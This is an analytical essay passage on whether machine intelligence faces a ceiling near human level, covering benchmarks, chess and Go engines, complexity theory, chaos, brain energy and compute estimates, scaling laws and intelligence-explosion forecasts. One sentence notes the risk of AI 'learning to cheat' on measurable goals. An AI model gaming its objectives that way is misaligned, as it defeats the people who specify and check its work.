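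The Remote Labor Index tests this kind of work by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid people to do, and counting how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

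The "no human ceiling" assumption concerns what happens to a task after AI catches up, so falling short of professionals doesn't contradict it. The index also couldn't show that machines had far surpassed people, because an agent that only just matched the professional on every project would get the same 100% as one that did far better work. Until machines can do this sort of job, the case for a system that surpasses people at nearly everything rests on extrapolation from tasks that are easy to check.

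Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Patel expects more of the progress in mathematics to carry over to other tasks. Developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models then proved useful for many other things. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replies that most of the work is turning a vague goal into something a computer can measure without the AI learning to cheat. If Wu is right, AI could improve slowly at wedding planning for a long time because the test is hard to write, not because wedding planners are closer than mathematicians to the limits of intelligence.

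### Faster, more often or better?

A machine can beat people by thinking faster, by making more attempts or by thinking better. Deep Blue relied heavily on speed. It examined about 200 million chess positions a second, so in three minutes it could examine 36 billion, which would take a person checking one a second more than 1,100 years. Its victory over Kasparov showed that a machine can play better chess under a time limit than slow neurons allow. It didn't show that Kasparov understood chess badly, because Deep Blue's judgement of each position was much cruder than his. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that machines with only human abilities could achieve things that people can't if they ran much faster and in much larger numbers.

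Later chess programs improved through both faster hardware and better algorithms. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that an old version of the program Stockfish gains 189 Elo points from running on a newer computer. That is between 30% and 50% of the progress over the same period, depending on how one measures the total. The rest came from better algorithms, which let programs play better with the same amount of computation.

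The balance between judgement and search is different in Go. Without looking ahead, AlphaGo Zero's neural network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. Looking ahead added more than 2,000 points. So the network's judgement alone was no better than the considered play of a good professional, and the program's large lead over people came from combining that judgement with fast search. But people also look ahead when they play, and no human could play at a professional's level without doing so.

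Repeated attempts are powerful wherever a success is easy to recognise. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand mediocre attempts will probably solve the problem, even though none of them shows better thinking than a person's. This could explain a machine's success at a problem that few people had tried, but it is a poor explanation for success at the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on for 167 years.

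It also doesn't fit most of OpenAI's October results. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result used about three hours of ordinary computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If a person thinks in words at 150 a minute, or about 200 tokens, that is between two weeks and ten months of full-time work. A mathematician could easily spend that long on a problem. The individual solutions therefore didn't need a superhuman amount of thought, although solving so many problems depended on machines working on thousands of them at once.

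One reason the model succeeded where specialists had not may be that it drew on more knowledge and connected it better. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant part of mathematics. He was stunned to find it, along with two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. People had invented the trick, but nobody had thought to use it on these problems. This is better thinking in a practical sense, though a person with a vast memory might also manage it.

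It is harder to say how much of the Riemann proof was the machine's own work. Torres, citing *Quanta Magazine*, notes that most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge's took months of expert guidance. The proof is firm evidence that a person and a machine together can go beyond what people had managed alone, but weaker evidence of what the machine can do by itself.

Chess players have also become stronger by learning from computers. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024) analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and concluded that AI has arguably improved human play. AI Impacts thinks even Carlsen's record rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs. If so, the grandmasters of the 1980s, who had no stronger player to learn from, had not reached the limit for human brains either.

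## Do all general thinkers meet the same limits?

Some arguments for a ceiling near human level start from logic, mathematics or physics, not from how brains evolved or what they are made of, so they apply to a warehouse full of computers as much as to a person. One is that people may already be able to understand everything there is to understand, in which case no mind could exceed ours the way ours exceeds an ant's. Another is that a smarter mind is possible but might achieve little more than we do, because problems get harder faster than minds get better.

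### Is anything beyond human understanding?

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, disagrees (*Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, Scientific American). He holds a form of universality, the claim that a mind able to follow any computation can, with enough time and memory, understand anything any other mind can.

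*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that one simple machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and paper can follow the same steps. If we lack speed or memory, we can use machines to get more, as we have long used paper. Deutsch argues that if some truth stayed out of reach even with this help, the world would not be explicable, and believing in such a truth would amount to believing in the supernatural.

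The claim about computing is correct, but it assumes unlimited time. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to produce that token, and would learn nothing about what the token meant. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language.

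The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. The ant might eventually work out human civilization, but the understanding would be more in the notebooks than in the ant. Deutsch's supporters can reply that nobody can teach an ant to use a notebook, whereas people invented general methods of computing and can teach them to each other. This difference is real, but it doesn't mean a person could get through that many notebooks in a lifetime.

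The part about explaining is less secure, because nobody has proved for explanations what Turing proved for computations. An explainer has to think of the explanation, while a computer only has to run the program it is given. In principle, anyone could find every short explanation by typing out every possible short text. But letters and spaces make about 10^1,431 different texts of 1,000 characters, so in practice, finding an explanation depends on which ideas come to mind first.

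A truth could be beyond us without being supernatural. For example, a theory might make sense only to someone who could keep fifty facts in mind at once. Deutsch would call this a shortage of memory, which better hardware could fix. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he says that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to think just as fast. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether "us" includes people who use such technology. Even on his view, an unaided brain is well short of the upper bound in speed and memory.

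Patel asked whether this universality extends to everybody, since one survey found that more than a fifth of American adults read too poorly to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch replied that, unless they have brain damage, such people lack the right knowledge or interest. He also guessed that even an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron. If he is right, an ape's brain could potentially grasp the same range of ideas as von Neumann's, so minds with the same range can differ enormously in what they achieve. Universality would then mean that no mind could eventually grasp ideas that people can't, but it would not rule out minds that grasp ideas sooner or use them better.

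One of OpenAI's proofs from October 2026 illustrates the difference. It settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how well fast methods can approximate the best answer, which had been open since 2002. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found "some alien craziness" in it and thought it impossible to read without AI help. With that help she could piece together some of its claims, as Deutsch would expect. People may well come to understand the proof, but no one had thought of its ideas in 24 years.

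### How much would more computing help?

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it contains only 44,850 pairs. But three billion users form about 10^2,229 groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

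P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). If the answer is no, there are some problems that no machine, however clever, can solve quickly once they are large enough.

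The effect is most severe when each added unit doubles the work. The best known method for one such problem, computing a number called the permanent from a square table with n rows, takes about 2^n steps. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a thousandfold increase in computing allows only about ten more rows. The table shows how much the rate of growth matters, starting with a computer that can just manage a problem of size 50:

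| Work grows in proportion to | Example | Size it can manage with 1,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| n | Reading a list | 50,000 |
| n² | Comparing every pair of items | about 1,600 |
| n³ | Multiplying two tables by the school method | 500 |
| 2^n | The permanent | 60 |

A chip that takes 10^15 steps a second could compute the permanent of a table with 66 rows in a day. A chip a thousand times as fast could do 76 rows, and a person who took one step a second for eight hours could do 14. So machines are already far ahead of people even on this problem, although further increases in speed add few rows.

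Some of these limits may reflect only the methods found so far. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the work needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow by at least some fixed percentage with each added yes-or-no choice. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this in 2026, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In November, both companies proved that the work of computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix must eventually outgrow every fixed power of n, at least for methods built from addition and multiplication, but not that it must double with each added row. Aaronson gives a 96% chance that P and NP are different.

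### Tasks on which people had nearly reached the limit

When somebody proves exactly where a limit is, we can check how close people had already come. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps by the school method, and by 2024 people had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI has proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the best possible method would be only about three times as fast as the best one people had found, if the two were otherwise equally efficient.

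The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows a case in which researchers came even closer to the limit. Suppose we want to divide people between two rooms so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are apart. A fast method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. OpenAI's results imply that no fast method can guarantee more, unless P equals NP. Researchers had therefore found the best possible guarantee about thirty years before anyone proved it was the best.

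So there are tasks other than noughts and crosses on which humans have reached, or nearly reached, the upper bound for any physical machine. These tasks are probably not typical, because a problem has to be fairly tidy before anyone can prove its limit. AI found the proofs, so people fell short on that related task.

*How Smart Are Humans?* speculates that the brain's way of learning and planning may also be close to the best possible, perhaps within a "small-ish polynomial factor". If so, AI would still gain from more speed, memory and data, but people could control its growth by rationing these. But a polynomial factor can be very large. If one method takes n steps and another takes n², the second is a million times slower when n is a million. A brain could therefore be close to optimal by the standards of complexity theory and still be far below the best machine in practice.

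### Why hard problems may not matter much

Gwern reconstructs the argument that computational complexity would make superintelligence unimpressive. According to this argument, most important tasks are in hard complexity classes, so the best thinker can solve only slightly larger problems than the rest of us. The best thinker therefore gains only slightly more, and the long-term consequences are small. Gwern thinks each of these steps is doubtful or false.

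First, an approximate answer is often good enough. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, is famously hard, but by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. This doesn't contradict the 87.8% limit, which concerns a different problem and a guarantee that has to hold even in the worst case. Real maps are usually much easier. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes a little too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI or people, since the codes that protect bank transfers depend on problems that are hard in ordinary cases too.

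A thinker can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. A chemist who can't calculate a molecule's behaviour exactly can use a simpler model or do an experiment.

Finally, a small advantage can decide a contest. Gwern calculates that a chess program with a 94% chance of beating Magnus Carlsen in each game would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Long plans magnify small differences even more. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% the chance of success is 37%, and at 99.99% it is 90%.

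The argument from complexity also has the problem that a creature at any level of intelligence could use it to conclude that it was near the limit. Gwern imagines a roundworm with 302 neurons arguing that mazes get exponentially harder, so a worm with 1,000 neurons would hardly do better. Mazes do get exponentially harder, but the worm is wrong about what more neurons can do. Complexity theory limits how well any physical machine can do certain tasks, but it gives no general reason for that limit to be just above human ability.

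### How far ahead could anyone forecast?

A superintelligent planner would also have to deal with chaos, in which tiny differences now lead to large differences later. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles at regular intervals. If a forecaster makes the initial error k times smaller, the forecast stays useful for longer by

doubling time × log₂(k)

Making the initial error a thousand times smaller therefore adds only about ten doubling times, for the same reason that a thousandfold more computing added ten rows. Whether that is a serious limit depends on how long the doubling time is. The figures below are approximate:

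| System | Time for an error to double | Gain from a start 1,000 times as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A 15 cm pencil balanced on its point | 0.07 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| The weather | 2 days | 20 days at most |
| The orbits of the inner planets | 3 million years | 30 million years |

The gain for weather is probably much less than 20 days. Errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in whole weather systems, so each improvement in accuracy extends the forecast by less than the one before. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at around two weeks, though this isn't settled. Good forecasts already reach about ten days, so people with computers may be fairly near the limit on this task. No level of intelligence would let us predict now whether it will rain in Paris on 1 July 2060.

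Chaos prevents only some kinds of weather forecast. Anyone can predict that July 2060 will be warmer in Paris than January 2060, because averages are much more stable than single days. Planetary orbits are chaotic too, but astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Chaos has little bearing on proving a theorem or designing a chip, because those tasks aren't hard due to small errors growing over time.

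A fast thinker can also control what it can't predict, an idea that Gwern traces to von Neumann. The lean of a metre-long stick slightly more than doubles in 0.2 seconds, which is about how long a person takes to react, so people can learn to balance one on a hand. A pencil's lean grows sevenfold in that time, so it falls before anyone can correct it. A machine that reacts in a thousandth of a second could keep the pencil upright, even if it couldn't predict which way the pencil would lean a few seconds later. Limits on forecasting therefore don't limit what a mind can achieve as severely.

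Nobody knows how fast errors grow in forecasts of politics or markets, where people react to the forecast. A superintelligence that wanted a particular result in thirty years would probably have to keep adjusting its plan, as a government does, but it could notice changes sooner and adjust more often.

### Do diminishing returns imply a ceiling?

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) lists several reasons to doubt that AI will improve itself at a runaway pace. One is that intelligence may have limits we don't know about. Walsh sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to such a limit, but also little reason to think the limit must be far above us.

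This is a fair warning against taking a distant ceiling for granted, but it doesn't make a ceiling just above us as likely as one far above us, because "just above us" covers a much narrower range. Suppose we knew only that the best possible machine was between one and a thousand times as good as people at some task, and we gave each doubling in that range the same probability. There are about ten doublings, so the limit would have about a 10% chance of being within the first. A different scale would give a different figure, and evidence about the particular task should count for more than any such estimate. Walsh doesn't argue for a low ceiling, and predicted in 2016 that AI would surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years.

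Walsh also shows how a system could go on improving forever and still stay below a fixed level. If each gain is a fraction r of the one before, all the gains together never exceed

first gain / (1 − r)

Suppose a system starts at level 1, first gains 0.5, and then gains half as much each time. It will never get past 2. If each gain is instead 90% of the last, the limit is 6. But if the gains are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, there is no limit, although reaching ten times the starting level takes more than 12,000 improvements. Returns diminish in all three cases, so we can't infer from diminishing returns alone whether there is a ceiling, or where it is.

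The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, argues from diminishing returns that an AI trying to improve itself would produce a less intelligent successor. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, he reasons, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, and the copy would be just as intelligent.

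The philosopher David Thorstad collects better evidence that returns diminish in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares looking for ideas to fishing in a pond where the fish that are easiest to catch are soon gone. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became about 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving at roughly the same exponential rate because companies spent far more on the research.

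Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Whether that is a poor return depends on the units used to measure performance. If every tenfold increase in computing added 200 Elo points to a program's rating, the rating would rise linearly, but the program's odds against a fixed opponent would roughly triple each time.

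Thorstad says these reasons don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible. They are mostly reasons to expect slower progress toward the upper bound, wherever it is. Bottlenecks come closest to setting a limit of their own. If the steps that take nine tenths of a process's time can be sped up without limit but the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process can never be more than ten times as fast. Someone testing whether a drug prevents a disease over five years has to wait five years, and a machine that designed a better drug in an afternoon would have to wait too, unless it found a different test.

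## How far above the human brain could machines go?

If machines can surpass people, the next thing a forecaster needs is a figure. Physics supplies the firmest one, because erasing information uses energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer which erases one bit must give off heat of at least

kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. How far the brain is from this limit depends on how much computing it does, which is much less certain.

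### How much does the brain compute?

Carlsmith tried several ways of estimating it in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The unit was the floating-point operation, a single sum or multiplication of the kind that computer chips do. The main method counts the signals that arrive at synapses and allows a few operations for each:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 signals a second) × (1 to 100 operations) = 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second

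Another method starts from the retina, one of the best-understood pieces of nervous tissue. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with a billion calculations a second. He multiplied a million nerve fibres by ten detections of an edge or a movement per fibre each second, and by 100 calculations per detection. The brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight or synapses. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's signals in detail need far more computing than Moravec estimated, though perhaps also far more than the job requires.

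| Basis of the estimate | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Signals at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Energy limit, if each operation erases at least one bit | 7 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10%. Estimates based on counting parts can easily be too high. For example, multiplying the 20 billion transistors in a V100 chip by their maximum switching rate of a billion times a second gives 2 × 10^19 operations a second, but the chip performs only about 10^14.

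If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it is about seven million times below the energy limit. This overstates the gap somewhat, because an operation on long numbers normally erases many bits. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the gap falls to a factor of about 7,000.

Direct measurements also suggest a wide gap. *Brain activity and cognition* cites work on blowflies in which one bit of visual information took around 5 × 10^−14 joules, about 17 million times the minimum, although the energy used varies a great deal between types of neuron. The physicist Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, told Open Philanthropy that the brain's real computation is almost certainly many orders of magnitude below the limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single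 bit along an axon. For instance, a signal at a synapse releases thousands of molecules, and the cells must then use energy to recover them.

One recent estimate contradicts the measurements, but it is a weak reason to set them aside. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, estimate that the brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second with 79% of the energy efficiency that Landauer's limit allows. If they are right, a machine that computes in the ordinary way could use almost no less energy than the brain. But their figures come from a model that places neurons on the surfaces of spheres, which they chose because that arrangement uses the least energy. They simulated at most 15,600 neurons and extrapolated to 86 billion. At one erased bit per operation, 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second would need only 0.02 watts at Landauer's limit,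 a thousandth of the brain's power, so the 79% depends heavily on how many bits the model counts and how much of the brain's power it includes.

### Faster signals and larger machines

Computers are still less energy-efficient than brains. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) reports that Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, did 1.685 × 10^18 operations a second on 21 megawatts. That is 80 billion operations per joule. A brain doing 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts would do 50 trillion per joule, about 600 times as many.

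Chips are still far from Landauer's limit, though. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, which is 200,000 times the minimum for erasing 32 bits. Fetching the numbers from memory takes roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Most of the possible savings are therefore in moving data, and engineers can achieve some of them by putting memory closer to the processor.

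Stiefel and Coggan argue that superintelligence built with present-day semiconductors would need more energy than civilization can supply. Their benchmark was the energy used by the Blue Brain Project, which simulated brain tissue in biological detail. That benchmark has the same weakness as counting a chip's transistors, since a machine doesn't have to imitate neurons to solve the problems that brains solve. For example, each of OpenAI's October 2026 proofs took about three hours of ordinary computing.

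Signal speed leaves more room for improvement than energy does. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while light travels through optical fibre at about 200 million metres a second. A signal in one of those nerves would take just over a thousandth of a second to cross a human brain. In that time light could travel through 250 kilometres of fibre, so a machine nearly as wide as Belgium could send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does. Brains can't grow without slowing down. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, an elephant's brain is about five million times as large as a honeybee's, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it.

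More computing power does not by itself mean more intelligence. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer could do 4 × 10^17 operations a second, 400 times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, but nobody had the software to make it do what a brain does. Better hardware lets the same software run faster or in more copies, but a million copies of a mediocre mathematician would not obviously match a great one. How much the extra computing helps also depends on the task.

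### How efficiently could a machine learn?

Estimating how far software could improve requires knowing how much computing a system needs to acquire an ability. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate this as part of a forecast of what would happen once AI could do all AI research.

Human learning is the natural benchmark for AI training. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain does about 10^24 operations in thirty years (about 10^9 seconds) while learning to be a capable adult. If the first AI able to take over AI research needed 10^28 operations of training, its software would be 10,000 times less efficient than the brain. We would then know that at least this much improvement was possible, because brains already learn that efficiently.

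Software that learns more efficiently than the brain would have no working example to copy. To estimate how much room for improvement there is above the brain, Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about ways to make learning more efficient, asked how large each gain might be, and had others review the results. One reviewer said the list could be missing other fundamental improvements, so Davidson and Houlden allowed for these too. Separate gains multiply, so three tenfold improvements would make software a thousand times as efficient. Multiplying the room above the brain by the room below it gives the total distance to the limit.

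Finally, they ran a simulation many times, varying this distance, the initial boost from automated research, and how quickly improvements get harder to find. They estimated about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

The distance to the limit is the least certain of these inputs. When a reader complained that its range was too narrow, one of the two authors agreed that the uncertainty was much larger than the simulation allowed, and said that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. A wider range should also put more probability on a limit close to the brain, in which case the explosion would be small.

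### The honeybee that learns for a million years

Part of the estimate rests on Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022 to find out how best to divide computing between a larger model and more data. Its developers found that a model's average error in predicting text was close to

1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The computing needed for training rises in proportion to N × D, so a model that is too large for its data wastes most of it.

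By this standard the human brain is grotesquely oversized. Suppose, very crudely, that each synapse is a parameter and each second of life is a token. Then N is 10^14 and D is 10^9 after thirty years. The term for size is 0.007 and the term for data is 1.24, so nearly all the avoidable error comes from too little experience. The formula then gives these results:

| Learner | Synapses | Time spent learning | Avoidable error | Computing, relative to the person |
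|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10^14 | 30 years | 1.25 | 1 |
| Cheapest learner with the same error | 250 million | 270 years | 1.25 | 1/47,000 |
| Brain the size of a honeybee's | a billion | a million years | 0.42 | 0.3 |

The second row shows how the formula can produce an enormous estimate of the room for improvement on the human brain. The third row is a version of an objection from James Tillman, who works with Davidson at the research organisation Forethought. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Tillman doubts the estimate because it implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. A honeybee has under a million neurons and about a billion synapses, according to Lemire (2017). It can navigate, recognise flowers and tell other bees where to find them. The formula ranks a honeybee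 that lived long enough well above a person, though few people would expect such a bee to master physics.

The objection is good, because the formula is being applied far beyond the evidence for it. Chinchilla's developers tested models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and the brain has thousands of times as many synapses as the largest model had parameters. They also measured how well the models predicted text, which is a different ability from inventing a theory. Some abilities may need a brain above a certain size, however much experience it has. The same Forethought discussion covers methods that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models. A bee-sized learner might not be able to use such methods.

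A million years of learning is more plausible for a machine than for a bee, however. A thousand copies of a program could each learn for a year and pool the results, which no group of animals can do nearly as well. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and a person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need almost 90,000 years to read that much. So machines already learn from far more experience than any person, although the supply of useful text is finite. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the room above the brain would shrink if the ideal learner couldn't be as small as a bee, but it wouldn't disappear, because it also draws on other kinds of improvement.

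Another reason to expect some room above the human brain is that a machine can start with everything its predecessor learned. People have to learn most of what they know from scratch, because the human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify the brain's 10^14 connections one by one. Carlsmith's report lists the size of the genome among the constraints on evolution.

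### How growth flattens near a ceiling

Even if the best possible learner is far more capable than the brain, AI progress could stop well before reaching it. Ord's list of ceilings suggests that the best neural network that could ever run on silicon might be much less capable than the best algorithm for the same chip, and both might be well below what physics allows. Resources are also limited, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and expanding beyond it would be slow.

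Whichever ceiling comes first, growth would probably slow before reaching it. A simple model of exponential growth has ability A rising at a rate of kA, so the more capable the system, the faster it improves. Ord adds a term that is negligible at first but eventually cancels this growth:

rate of growth = kA − kA²/K

The ceiling is K. When A is 1% of K, growth is 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling. It is 50% slower when A is half of K and 90% slower when A is 90% of K. The curve is S-shaped, and its lower part looks almost exactly like unlimited growth.

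The speed of improvement can reach a limit before ability does. Each round in which an AI improves its successor takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. Rewriting the instructions and tools around a model may take seconds, designing a better training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades. If automation keeps shortening the rounds, the growth rate keeps rising. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential, provided each round still multiplies ability by the same amount. Ord expects that AI would go through both stages before its ability began to level off near a ceiling.

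### The case for an early plateau

According to the thesis of asymptotic intelligence, ability approaches a fixed level as resources grow, and each further gain is smaller and takes more resources than the last. On this view, machines will soon reach the point where more resources add little ability.

The Chinchilla formula has this shape. Halving the size term takes nearly eight times as many parameters and halving the data term takes twelve times as much data, so halving the avoidable error takes about 90 times the computing. No amount of computing removes the 1.69, which reflects how unpredictable people's writing is. A model that reached this limit would use everything the preceding text can reveal about the next word and would predict text far better than any person, so a score can level off well above human performance.

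A better argument for an early plateau is that researchers may be perfecting the wrong kind of algorithm. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle would most likely explain a lack of superintelligence in 2036. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, answered that it depends on the gap between the current recipe, a transformer improved by trial and error, and the best learner that a chip could run. If the gap is large, a great many automated researchers could refine the recipe to its limit without finding anything better.

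Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described another kind of plateau, in which AI becomes extremely good at whatever people can turn into a benchmark but stays mediocre in the real world. He thought this unlikely, because training on some tasks already improves performance on others. Either kind of plateau could occur even if human intelligence is far below the limit for physical machines. Such a plateau could last for decades until one good idea ended it, much as the hominin brain stopped growing for long periods and then started again.

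### Ten times the brain, or a million?

The height of the ceiling makes little difference to a forecast at first. Suppose that software has just matched the brain's efficiency and would double every year if nothing held it back. With the formula above, its efficiency relative to the brain would be:

| Years after matching the brain | Ceiling at 10 times | Ceiling at a million times |
|---|---|---|
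| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 32 |
| 10 | 9.9 | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 10 | about 510,000 |

After a year the two forecasts differ by only about a tenth, which is probably less than the error in any measurement of software efficiency. Anyone who waited for progress to slow before choosing between them would therefore learn the answer late. Hardware could follow a similar path. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that if chips had a millionfold improvement left when they matched the brain, achieving it would take perhaps two decades at current rates, though Cannell himself argues that much less improvement would be left.

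Self-improvement would shorten these times. Ord describes a toy model in which the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last. Without a limit on speed, ability would become infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, and growth doesn't level off along the way, the system passes ten times its starting level after about three and a half years and a million times after about five. The ceiling matters a great deal to a forecaster who expects this kind of growth, because the system would go from a modest advantage to an overwhelming one in only about a year and a half. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to begin in 2027.

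The ceiling also affects how much a head start matters. As long as ability doubles every month, a company three months behind has an eighth of the leader's ability. If the ceiling is low, the leader soon stalls near it and the others catch up. If the ceiling is a million times above the brain, the leader could stay far ahead for long enough to make the lead permanent.

Even a low limit on how efficient AI can be would not keep its effects close to human level. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a data centre with 100,000 chips that each do 10^15 operations a second has about as much computing power as 100,000 brains. If its software were ten times as efficient as a brain, it could do the work of a million people who never slept and could share what they learned. We can't work out from the number of operations whether it could also think of things that no person would, because that depends on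 the quality of its thinking.
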